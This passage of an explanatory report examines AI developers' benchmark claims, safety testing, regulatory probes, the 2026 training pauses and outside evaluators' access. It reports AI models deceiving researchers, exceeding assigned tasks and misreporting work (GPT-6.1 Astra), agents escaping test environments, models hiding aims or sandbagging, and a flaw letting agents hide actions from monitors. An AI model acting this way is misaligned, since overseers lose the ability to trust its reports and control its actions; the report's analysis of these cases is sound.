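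The FTC's inquiry is broader but at an earlier stage. The agency confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted the next day that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

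On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for the details. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

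The request for marketing materials matters most for exaggerated claims, because it lets investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, which outsiders have rarely been able to do. The FTC can also treat a practice as unfair, even if the company never said anything false, when the practice causes serious harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The inquiry could therefore lead to a case about the companies' security rather than their claims, or end without a case.

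### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, ahead of its November listing. Securities law makes a company more liable for this document than for a blog post. If it contains a material misstatement, or leaves out a material fact that investors needed or the law required, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

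The sums at stake are far larger than under SB 53. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If it had concealed a serious failure in its safety tests, and the shares fell to $60 when the truth came out, buyers who still held all of those shares could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something else had caused part of the fall.

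Investors who think Anthropic misled them can sell their shares or sue, but they can't replace its leaders. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, and a trust elects most of the directors.

Anthropic's models now contribute to its own research, and the company warns in its prospectus that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. It also warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. The company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

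Anthropic is more guarded about its own judgement. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise every capability it should restrict. The article adds that other developers may not take similar precautions, which could leave risks that Anthropic can't fix alone.

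Anthropic warns that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough computing power or uses it badly. It was blunter about competition in a draft that Wang and Soni (2026) described in September in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In that draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", and said that new models drive customers' use and therefore its revenue. It also conceded that a model's awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

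These passages support part of the theory of racing. Anthropic, a leading developer, believes it must keep releasing models to compete and accepts that testing may fall behind. But it is describing what could happen, and it doesn't admit to having shortened a test. Most of what it writes about evaluation concerns the speed of AI research and models that conceal things, problems that a company with no rivals would also face.

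Liability encourages this kind of candour because leaving out a known danger can be expensive. It also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since adding a warning costs little and may help in court. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, spent about 38 pages on them when it listed. Anthropic may be more honest, more worried or better advised by its lawyers, and the page counts don't show which.

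The blogger thezvi, who read the full text closely, describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate with a few parts that matter. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Many news stories presented the same document as startlingly grim. Both reactions make sense, because a warning of possible catastrophe is dramatic for a share offering but mild compared with some of what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere.

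The draft also gave no figure for spending on safety research, though Anthropic had said earlier that month that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. An investor could use such a figure to compare Anthropic with its rivals or its own past, which makes it much more useful than a general warning that safety work is "resource-intensive."

Courts give companies some reason to write specific warnings, because a specific warning protects a forecast better than a generic one. A warning that something "could" happen can itself mislead if it has already happened. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that the company had presented security failures as only a possibility after discovering one. An AI developer that warns that its models "may" escape a test environment should therefore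 disclose any past escapes.

Statements of belief also carry some legal risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share offering isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that writes "we believe our models are safe" after rushing or skipping safety tests could mislead investors in the same way.

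On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is hard to enforce because Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough, and a promise is not a lie merely because the company later breaks it. Investors would have a better case if internal records showed that the company had already decided to release a model on a fixed date regardless of the test results.

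They could also cite the prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand, finances and results. Having told investors that safety affects the company's value, Anthropic could hardly argue in court that a false claim about a safety test was too trivial to matter to them.

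## Does competition always push towards haste and exaggeration?

Competition doesn't always push developers towards haste and exaggeration, and it isn't the only cause of either. Academic researchers inflate results without a product to sell, and a developer can sometimes gain by making its model look weaker than it is. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while competing closely, though some of their restraint was also good for business.

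### Are scores inflated across the field?

Cases like Llama 4 don't show how common inflated scores are, because people mostly investigate scores that already look suspicious. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for inflation across the field in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study, which includes Google's own models. They disclose this and have published their code, so others can repeat the analysis.

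One study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty has a predicted score of 73%. The estimated capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

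Ho and colleagues looked for inflated scores by estimating each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that developers publicise and once from benchmarks that they don't. They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight large developers had ever reported a score on it. If developers train for these benchmarks, or publicise only those on which they do well, their models should look more capable on the publicised benchmarks than on the others.

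The benchmarks that developers ignore tend to be newer and harder, so this test used only benchmarks created since 2024. It compared nine publicised ones, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, with ten others. Estimating each set separately produces two different scales, so the researchers included one benchmark in both sets to link the scales. They repeated the comparison with a different linking benchmark each time.

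On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the publicised set. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the faster pace of 0.69 units a year they found after April 2024. At 0.55 units a year, the gap would be more than a fifth of a year's progress. Both rates put it at between two and three months.

The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each linking benchmark, to see how often chance would produce such a gap. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, meaning that a random division would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, so the study found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they publicise or report them selectively.

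This is good evidence against very large inflation, but the test could easily miss a smaller amount. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the gap would have been significant only if it had reached about 0.2 units, or four months' progress. The observed gap of 0.12 units is nearly as large as the 0.14 between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 in the same study. It equals two to three months' progress, which is longer than the median lead of seven weeks on Epoch AI's index, so inflation of that size could decide which developer appears to be ahead.

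The test also averages over all developers. If one of eight developers, each with the same number of models, inflated its scores by 0.4 units and the others were honest, the average would rise by only 0.05. And some kinds of inflation never entered the data. Ho and colleagues left out models heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. They did not use Chatbot Arena, where Meta entered a different version of Llama 4. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, so those results would not have been affected by a harness that raised scores in a developer's launch table.

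A significant gap would not have proved misconduct either. Developers tend to publicise tests of skills that their customers want, and they have good reason to train for those skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images, perhaps only because Anthropic cares more about programming than about images.

### Errors without a product race

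*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes similar errors in academic research. Data leakage happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Contamination is one form of leakage. For example, a model that predicts who has high blood pressure will seem more accurate than it is if its data include who takes blood-pressure drugs.

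Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared.

Academics also compete, for jobs, grants and space in journals. But they did not have to launch a product before a rival did, and their results were still inflated. Frontier developers would probably publish some inflated scores even if they had no commercial rivals.

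Honest errors can inflate reported scores because people look harder for a mistake when a result disappoints them. Suppose one test run in five has a bug, and half of these bugs add 5 points to the score while the other half subtract 5. A team that fixes every bug that lowers a score, and none that raises one, will report scores that are 0.5 points too high on average. OpenAI was right to examine the ARC-AGI-3 harness that gave its model a low score, but a developer has much less reason to examine a score it likes. Competition can make this worse by leaving no time to recheck good results.

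Some evidence suggests that commercial motives matter as well. Singh and colleagues traced dozens of private test versions on Chatbot Arena to Meta and Google but none to academic groups. However, the academic groups may have lacked the money to build so many versions.

AI developers also have reasons to hurry that don't come from competition. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he had come to believe AI would be the best way to speed up the search for treatments. Someone who believes this has a reason to hurry even without a rival, because each month of delay harms sick people. Investors who want their money back would also press a monopolist to sell a product.

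The best way to measure the effect of competition would be to watch a frontier developer with no rivals, but none exists. OpenAI came closest around the launch of GPT-4, and its testing periods became shorter after rivals caught up, as we would expect if competition shortens testing. But testers' methods and the models also changed over those years, and one company's history can't separate these causes.

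### When a low score pays

Under a safety framework, a developer whose model has a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a launch. The developer therefore has a motive to underestimate how dangerous its model is, while its sales staff want the model to look as capable as possible.

The same model can score high in an announcement and low in a safety evaluation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts, and a framework requires extra safeguards at 50%. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores 30% and the safeguards aren't needed. If they allow five independent attempts and count any success, it scores 83%. A developer could use five attempts in its announcement and one in its safety evaluation, and both numbers would be accurate. A safety test that is too short or uses poor tools also understates what the model can do, which can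 save the developer the cost of extra safeguards.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Language models can be trained to do something similar. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and co-authors trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. Their experiment shows that a dishonest developer could hide a model's abilities from testers, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so.

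The best-known decisions by frontier developers were cautious. OpenAI took precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra before its tests had shown that the precautions were needed, and Anthropic has done the same with its own models. These companies accepted a disadvantage that they might have avoided by testing less. But we know about these decisions because the companies announced them. If a developer stopped its tests early and reported a low score, outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

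Wanting to advertise a model's abilities can also keep a developer honest about its dangers. OpenAI could hardly advertise a score of 100% on ExploitBench and then report in the system card that Astra was poor at attacking computers. This check works for cybersecurity because many customers want a model that is good at finding software flaws. It does little for biological weapons, since no developer wants to advertise that its model can help make one.

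### Danger as advertising

Some critics suspect that warnings of danger are a form of advertising, because a company that says its product could threaten the world is also saying that the product is powerful. OpenAI faced this charge in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The model got far more attention than an ordinary release would have brought, but a cautious company that had misjudged the risk would also have withheld the model and released it later.

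The companies reply that they believe the warnings and that the public needs them. Amodei argues that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry. He has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, years before Anthropic had a product to sell. Altman called for limits on superintelligence in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

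Sincere warnings can still bring in customers, so asking what a company gives up by issuing a warning is more useful than asking whether its executives mean it. A company gives up nothing by saying that AI may one day be extremely dangerous, and the statement may impress investors. It gives up more when it withholds a function that customers would pay for, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cybersecurity tools, though limited access can also make a product more desirable.

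A developer gains most by making dramatic warnings about future AI while reporting low scores on tests where a high score would oblige it to spend money now. Readers can guard against this by giving more weight to a developer's results on named tests than to its general statements about danger.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can raise standards, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices if these attract the best staff. He reports that customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without coordination.

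Rivals have already copied Anthropic's safety framework and its promise to let in embedded evaluators. OpenAI also advertises safety. Its launch page for Astra described a new test, based on the Hugging Face breach, that measures how often a model goes beyond its assigned target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. That result doesn't rule out rare failures, but OpenAI evidently thinks customers want a model that stays within its limits.

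Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. Anthropic can do more to raise other developers' standards if it leads, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent when the company isn't leading. That weakens the case for leading, since Anthropic could set much the same example from second place and put less pressure on its rivals to hurry.

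In a hypothetical case, three careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%. Anthropic then enters, with a 5% chance of causing one itself. If its example lowers each rival's risk to 8%, the total falls to 26%. If its presence also makes the rivals hurry, so that their risk falls only to 9%, the total rises to 28%. Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the total lower than it would be without the company. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example lowers rivals' risk or how much the added competition raises it, and small differences between these effects determine whether the total rises or falls.

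Copying another company's precautions can only make a rival as careful as that company. Someone who thinks Anthropic's precautions fall far short of what the danger requires will not be much comforted if everyone adopts them. Companies can also copy a rival's decision to weaken its safety commitments, and Anthropic and several others have now weakened their pledges to pause.

The evidence from recruiting rests on what new staff tell the companies they turned down. People who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that had little to do with their decision, and rivals may then overestimate how much candidates care about it. That overestimate would still be useful if the practice is a good one, but recruits' stated reasons are a poor measure of how strongly competition for staff rewards safety.

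### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic took four notable steps to slow down in the second half of 2026:

| Step | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen security after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
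| OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A successor followed on November 17 | The model did not stay reliably within its authority |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To reach a higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. The first came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The second began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet.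 OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on October 1. It needed to do this testing and repair regardless of what its rivals were doing.

OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but it has not quantified it. Eleven days is more than a fifth of the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

OpenAI seems to have given up more when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI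 Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. That was between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on the intended date in October. OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to judge whether the new model also corrected the earlier one's faults.

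A model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is both dangerous and a bad product. A company that gives such a model access to its accounts or email could lose a lot of money and might then switch to Anthropic, so competition probably gave OpenAI a reason to wait. Competition gives less reason to wait for a test of whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest, because no accident forced it. WPXI reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help improve later ones.

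The delay's cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic will keep earning more than $9 billion every six weeks from its current models, and it can use the idle computers to improve those models or serve more customers. The loss is that its next generation will arrive later, which matters only if a rival gets ahead in the meantime or customers would have paid a lot more for the new model.

The delay is also small compared with how much faster Anthropic now works. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic is delaying only one stage of training, but even if it stopped all work for six weeks and kept up that pace for the other 46, it would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

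### Did rivals follow, and could anyone check?

In some models of the race, one firm's convincing commitment to go slower leads its rivals to slow down too. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI paused in September in response to its own accidents, and Anthropic's delay came two months later, so neither company clearly followed the other. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI proposed shared limits for the industry but no matching delay of its own. Chinese companies kept launching models in September, though they must have trained most of these before OpenAI's pause. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or SpaceXAI slowed down in response.

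OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Its rivals have the same difficulty with OpenAI, which did not announce until October 23 that training had resumed on October 1. For those three weeks, another company holding back out of solidarity might have been doing so alone.

Parts of OpenAI's account can be checked. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is good evidence that OpenAI did serious security work, though it doesn't prove that training stopped.

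METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

There is less public evidence of Anthropic's delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might just have finished one round of initial training and be moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. From outside, a normal gap between two rounds would look the same as a deliberate delay. Another commenter replied that employees would expose such a trick now that Amodei has made the claim so publicly. That is a fair point, since many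 of them must know the original schedule. METR's review also shows that Anthropic is willing to let outsiders see some of its internal data.

OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If progress slowed, these figures should show it. But they come from OpenAI's internal code and are hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. For now, rivals could not verify them independently.

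### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, from $91.88 to $106.45. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, and a six-week delay seems unlikely to have been worth that much.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index also gained 1.45% that day, and that Anthropic's shares had already gained about 11% on the Friday before the announcement. MSCI was adding Anthropic to some of its stock indexes, which obliges certain funds to buy the shares. An analyst had also estimated that Anthropic's revenue could approach an annual rate of $89.1 billion by December. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the index additions and the revenue estimate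 as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news.

The announcement also came on only Anthropic's seventh day of trading, when its share price was volatile. The shares had fallen 26.5% in the four days after their debut, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), and were recovering along with those of other AI companies. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they rose another 9.3% to a record $122.18 three days after the announcement. Economists estimate the effect of a piece of news by comparing a share's movement that day with its normal movement, which can't be established for a company that has been listed for only a week and a half.

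Even a reliable estimate could be explained in several ways. Investors might have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, taken it as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead, or expected it to make no difference because the gap in training was coming anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing how customers, staff and share prices responded in the months after many such announcements by several companies. That comparison isn't possible yet because there have been only a handful of pauses, all in the second half of 2026.

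## What would make claims and testing more reliable?

A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. Requiring a developer to publish more gives its testers no extra time, and a developer whose testers have more time can still publish only its best results. Neither change helps outsiders check a promise about what happens inside the company. By December 2026, researchers had worked out in some detail how developers should report tests, and a few outside evaluators had begun to get much better access. In the United States, rules that would give testers more time were still proposals.

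### What belongs in a system card

Many system cards leave out basic facts about how the developer ran its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard to fix this, starting with benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

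Under the standard, a developer explains which threat a test relates to and which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. It reports the number of questions, how it graded the answers, exactly which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It also reports how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is, and compares the model with people or explains why it can't. Finally, it states what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, whether it registered this in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements.

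Some of these details would have helped settle the arguments over Astra's hallucination rate and Llama 4's scores. Time for interpretation also matters, because a developer can test for weeks and then give its staff one afternoon to decide what the results mean.

Publishing some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the card.

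The standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test. The developer could also leave out a test that went badly, because the checklist doesn't require a list of unreported tests.

### Blocking selective reporting

Registering tests in advance would show readers when a developer had left out results. Before running any tests, the developer would give an outsider a list of the tests, settings, number of attempts and model versions it planned to try. If it registered 20 benchmarks and published only its five best scores, readers would know that 15 results were missing and could assume the worst about them, as buyers do in Grossman's theory.

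There is some evidence from medicine that requiring researchers to name their main outcome in advance makes results more reliable. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when the requirement was in place, only two (8%) did. Other things also changed in those years, so the requirement may not explain the whole drop.

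An AI test is much easier to repeat than a drug trial, so registration is easier to cheat. A developer could run 20 benchmarks in private, then register only the five with good results. Registration therefore works best when an outsider runs the test or can inspect the company's logs.

Withholding the test questions from developers deals with contamination, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen and will find it harder to write close imitations. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the questions pass through those computers during the test, so the organisers still need an agreement about who may keep them.

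Secret questions can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each flaw would stop being useful for testing once someone published or repaired it.

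Publishing the score of every submitted version would stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and keeping only the luckiest score, which withholding test questions does not prevent. In the earlier example of 27 equally good versions on Chatbot Arena, readers who saw every score would know that the typical version scored about 20 points below the best, and that luck alone would produce about that much spread. When the versions differ in quality, the site can retest the one the developer chose.

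The operator of a leaderboard can enforce this rule because it sees every entry, but it can't see versions that the developer compared on its own machines. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the same practice could spread to tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer wanting to avoid extra safeguards would choose the lowest-scoring version.

### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

More reliable claims and testing depend largely on outsiders who can look inside a company and publish what they find. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods, limited access and costly benchmarks to this dependence.

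An evaluator in that position can hardly turn down a bad offer, because if it refuses three days of testing it may get none. The developer can also give its next model to someone else. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer that picks its own evaluators can pick those whose methods tend to find the fewest problems.

Evaluators don't always lose access when they criticize a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI might automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff was too small and its questions too crude. Anthropic later gave METR more access. This example involves only one company and one evaluator, though, and Anthropic wanted to show at the time that it welcomed scrutiny.

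Embedded evaluators are meant to be less dependent on the developer. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

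METR was the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators on the top two levels can publish without permission, but those on the lowest, such as SecureBio, need it. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme and named its first four groups in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier asked for considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

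Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes two protections. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, and METR doesn't share the embedded team's work with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

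In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Reading internal reviews and incident reports could take up most of the researchers' time, and the company produces more of these as it grows. He would still rather have six researchers than none. They can check a particular claim, such as the date a training run began.

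### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, is the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the investigation is separate from the embedded scheme and began before it.

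METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, records of how much code staff wrote, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list and adds that Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

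METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including unreleased models affected the estimate; Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

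METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier speed, so without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

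In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI does half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes about 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the company works only about 1.85 times as fast.

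The review also found that Anthropic had described its progress too cautiously. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

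The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers the wrong impression. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which outsiders could not have known from the public report alone.

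The public still can't check METR's conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

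That may be true of a public document, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. The estimate also has limits, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate progress on real work, and because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

No outsider has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. The two companies may differ, or one may be wrong about the cause.

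### What the law requires

Anthropic could have refused to let METR in. A law can make some disclosure compulsory, and three laws already do so or soon will:

| Law | What developers of the most powerful models must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
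| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The two state laws mainly address failure to disclose and late reporting. California's law, which also bans some false statements about catastrophic risk, doesn't require a developer to hire an outside auditor or test for any minimum time. A company could comply after one hurried week of testing as long as it described the testing accurately.

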